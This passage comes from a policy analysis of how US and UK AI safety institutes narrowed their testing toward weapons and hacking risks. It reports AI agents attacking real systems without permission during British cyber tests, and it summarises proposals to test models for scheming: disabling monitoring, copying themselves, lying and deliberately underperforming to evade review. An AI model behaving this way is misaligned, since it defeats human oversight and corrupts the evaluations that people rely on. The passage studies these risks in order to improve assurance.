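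Because the NSA's standard is classified, outside experts are also less able to notice if it leaves out a whole kind of risk.

All three explanations are plausible, but the evidence for them is mostly indirect. CAISI doesn't publish how many of its staff work on each subject, and no official has said publicly that a classified test took priority over one for autonomy or privacy.

### Was it the change of government?

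The list shrank in June and again in July 2025, soon after a new administration took over, and the officials responsible gave political reasons. If the exchange had caused the narrowing, the list should have shrunk gradually as classified work grew. Lutnick complained that people had used national security as a pretext for "censorship and regulations". The instruction to delete diversity from NIST's guide was unrelated to the nuclear agency's expertise.

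Carvao saw the renaming as a change of priorities. MacKenzie, writing for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* that the core mission had carried on under a new name. Both have a point, since the center kept its weapons and cyber tests but lost the parts of its remit that dealt with people's rights.

The political explanation is harder to apply to Britain. Labour, which took over from the Conservatives in July 2024, was hardly hostile to work on discrimination, yet its government told the institute not to focus on bias. Ministers announced the change less than four weeks after Trump took office, so they may have wanted to stay close to Washington. They may also have thought that security was what the institute did best, in which case the exchange could have been part of the cause.

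The exchange doesn't force a government to give up testing for loss of control. The British institute offered OpenAI and Anthropic much the same inducement as CAISI did, got similarly deep access, and kept testing for it.

The exchange may do more to preserve a narrow remit than to create one. A future president could quickly restore Biden's list, but by then the agencies would have years of practice in testing for weapons and hacking, the developers would be used to those tests, and CAISI might have nobody who knew how to test for discrimination. The agencies, the developers and CAISI would have no strong reason to ask for the old list.

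### Does a security framing lower the standard?

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Heidy Khlaaf, the critic of Anthropic's nuclear classifier, and her colleague Sarah Myers West argue that the AI industry has used national security to escape the standards that apply to other dangerous technologies. In their view, the damage extends beyond which risks governments test for.

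They start with how engineers learned to judge nuclear power. Chauncey Starr, who had worked on the wartime bomb project, first asked how much risk a society would accept, and only then whether a reactor was safe. He suggested an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, comparable to the risks of ordinary life. He thought that in a democracy, technical experts should estimate the risk and the public's representatives should decide how much is acceptable.

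For AI, nobody has set such a limit. Khlaaf and West argue that companies and "AI safety" organisations have introduced their own limits, justifying them by a race with China and speculative threats to human existence. These groups have also borrowed terms such as "safety case" and "red-teaming" from safety engineering and given them looser meanings, so a military AI system can appear to have passed a rigorous assessment when it hasn't. They think this weakens security, because the armed forces end up relying on systems that fail unpredictably and that adversaries can exploit.

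Much of this argument concerns military AI, where it is most convincing. The Pentagon already has a system safety standard that defines levels of acceptable risk, so a weaker test for AI would lower the requirements. It is harder to show that CAISI has lowered a threshold for commercial chatbots, because no comparable threshold existed.

Still, people could easily misuse CAISI's results in the way Khlaaf and West fear. Suppose CAISI finds that a model gives little help with chemical weapons. That result would be no evidence that the model can reliably tell a civilian vehicle from a military one, but a salesman could mention the government's test and the Pentagon's interest in the same presentation.

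Khlaaf and West's argument also doesn't support adding loss of control to CAISI's remit, as many critics of that remit would like. They see the preoccupation with existential risk as part of the problem. They want limits that democratic institutions have agreed on, and tests strict enough to enforce them. The number of risks a government tests for doesn't determine how strict its tests are.

Supporters of the narrower approach reply that it is politically durable. LawAI, a research organisation, wrote that equipping the government to guard against the weapons risks in the Action Plan "should be a bipartisan priority". MacKenzie attributed CAISI's survival to support from lawmakers of both parties, industry and the public. The bill that the House Science Committee (2026) took up in June would put security in the centre's name, making it the Center for AI Security and Innovation. Members of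 both parties objected when CAISI stopped publishing its reports.

CAISI's 40 evaluations by May 2026 also suggest that a narrow remit gets tests done. An institute that Republicans associated with diversity policy might not have lasted long enough to do them. Nobody can check this, and despite bipartisan support CAISI still has neither a large budget nor a permanent head. The reply doesn't answer the critics' main point, because tests can be popular and frequent without showing that a model is safe to use.

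### When the agents acted on their own

In the summer of 2026, tests of how well AI models could hack also produced evidence of what they might do without permission, which made loss of control harder to treat as speculation. *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that models from Anthropic and OpenAI acted against real people during the British AI Security Institute's cyber tests. The institute explained that it had given the agents internet access because a real attacker would have it. In a small number of runs, the agents used that access against real systems.

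The institute then tightened its controls with help from the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of Britain's signals intelligence agency. Security expertise evidently has some use against loss of control, because people who know how to keep intruders out of a network also know something about containing an AI agent.

The US government's responses included no public plan to test for loss of control itself. The benchmark behind August's cyber framework measures only hacking ability.

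Such a test can miss the models most likely to attack without permission. Take two imaginary models that each perform a million tasks. Model A starts an unauthorised attack in one task out of 10,000 and succeeds in 70% of its attacks. Model B starts one in every 100 tasks but succeeds only 10% of the time. The number of successful attacks is

Model A: 1,000,000 × 0.0001 × 0.7 = 70

Model B: 1,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 1,000.

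A benchmark with its threshold at a 50% success rate would flag Model A but not Model B, although B would break into about 14 times as many systems. The benchmark would still be worth having because A's attacks might be more serious, but it couldn't replace a test of how often a model attacks without being asked.

De Mooy also argues that testing each model by itself may not reveal dangerous results that come from combining models. Many AI products now consist of several models that call on one another and share tools and data.

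Alignment did enter federal policy through September's voluntary pact. The companies agreed to "monitor the capabilities and alignment" of their models, Duball reported, but they are to do the monitoring themselves. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a commentary from the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomed the pact as a path towards self-regulation.

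Trump told reporters that it was very hard for somebody to come in and "get into these models". He suggested a committee of about ten people to oversee the whole enterprise, according to Rugaber and colleagues. ABC News reported that he also asked his council of science advisers for a report on risks. Under the October order to report incidents, the government could learn what had gone wrong, but only afterwards.

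CAISI may be testing for loss of control without saying so, since it now publishes little about American models. It probably wouldn't need new instructions, because Lutnick told it to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as" the three he named. Those three were examples, and AI agents have now demonstrated loss of control too.

The Action Plan also recommends a research programme on controlling AI systems and understanding their inner workings, led by the Pentagon's research agency with CAISI's help. Its reason is that the armed forces can't safely rely on systems whose behaviour they can't predict.

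Pistillo and Stix (2025), in *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security*, build on that reasoning. They wrote for Apollo Research, which specialises in testing for scheming. A model schemes when it pursues goals its users didn't intend and hides this from them. The Pentagon already requires AI to be "reliable" and "governable", so that operators can switch off a system that misbehaves. Pistillo and Stix argue that a scheming model would be neither. They propose testing whether a model disables its monitoring, tries to copy itself elsewhere, lies, or deliberately does badly on a test. Agencies would also attack their own containment measures and write down in advance which results they would accept.

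Deliberate underperformance is also a problem for the security tests. A model that recognised the NSA's benchmark and hid its ability could score below the threshold and avoid further review. Even an agency that cares only about hacking therefore has a reason to check whether models behave honestly during tests.

Pistillo and Stix suggest that the Pentagon make these tests a condition of its contracts. This would rely on the Pentagon's power as a customer, so a developer that sold nothing to the government could ignore the requirement. Officials and developers might also disagree about what counts as misbehaviour. A model that refuses an intelligence agency's request because of its developer's privacy rules is doing what the developer intended, but officials might call it unreliable. Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department was largely about whose intentions Claude should follow.

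*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (November 2026) proposes going further by putting loss of control on the same official scale as weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks. NIST, the national laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would set the hazard levels together, much as the Energy Department grades nuclear facilities. Each level would require its own safeguards, which independent examiners would check from inside the companies. The government would have six months to publish the levels, so the agencies that lack an archive on loss of control would have to start building one.
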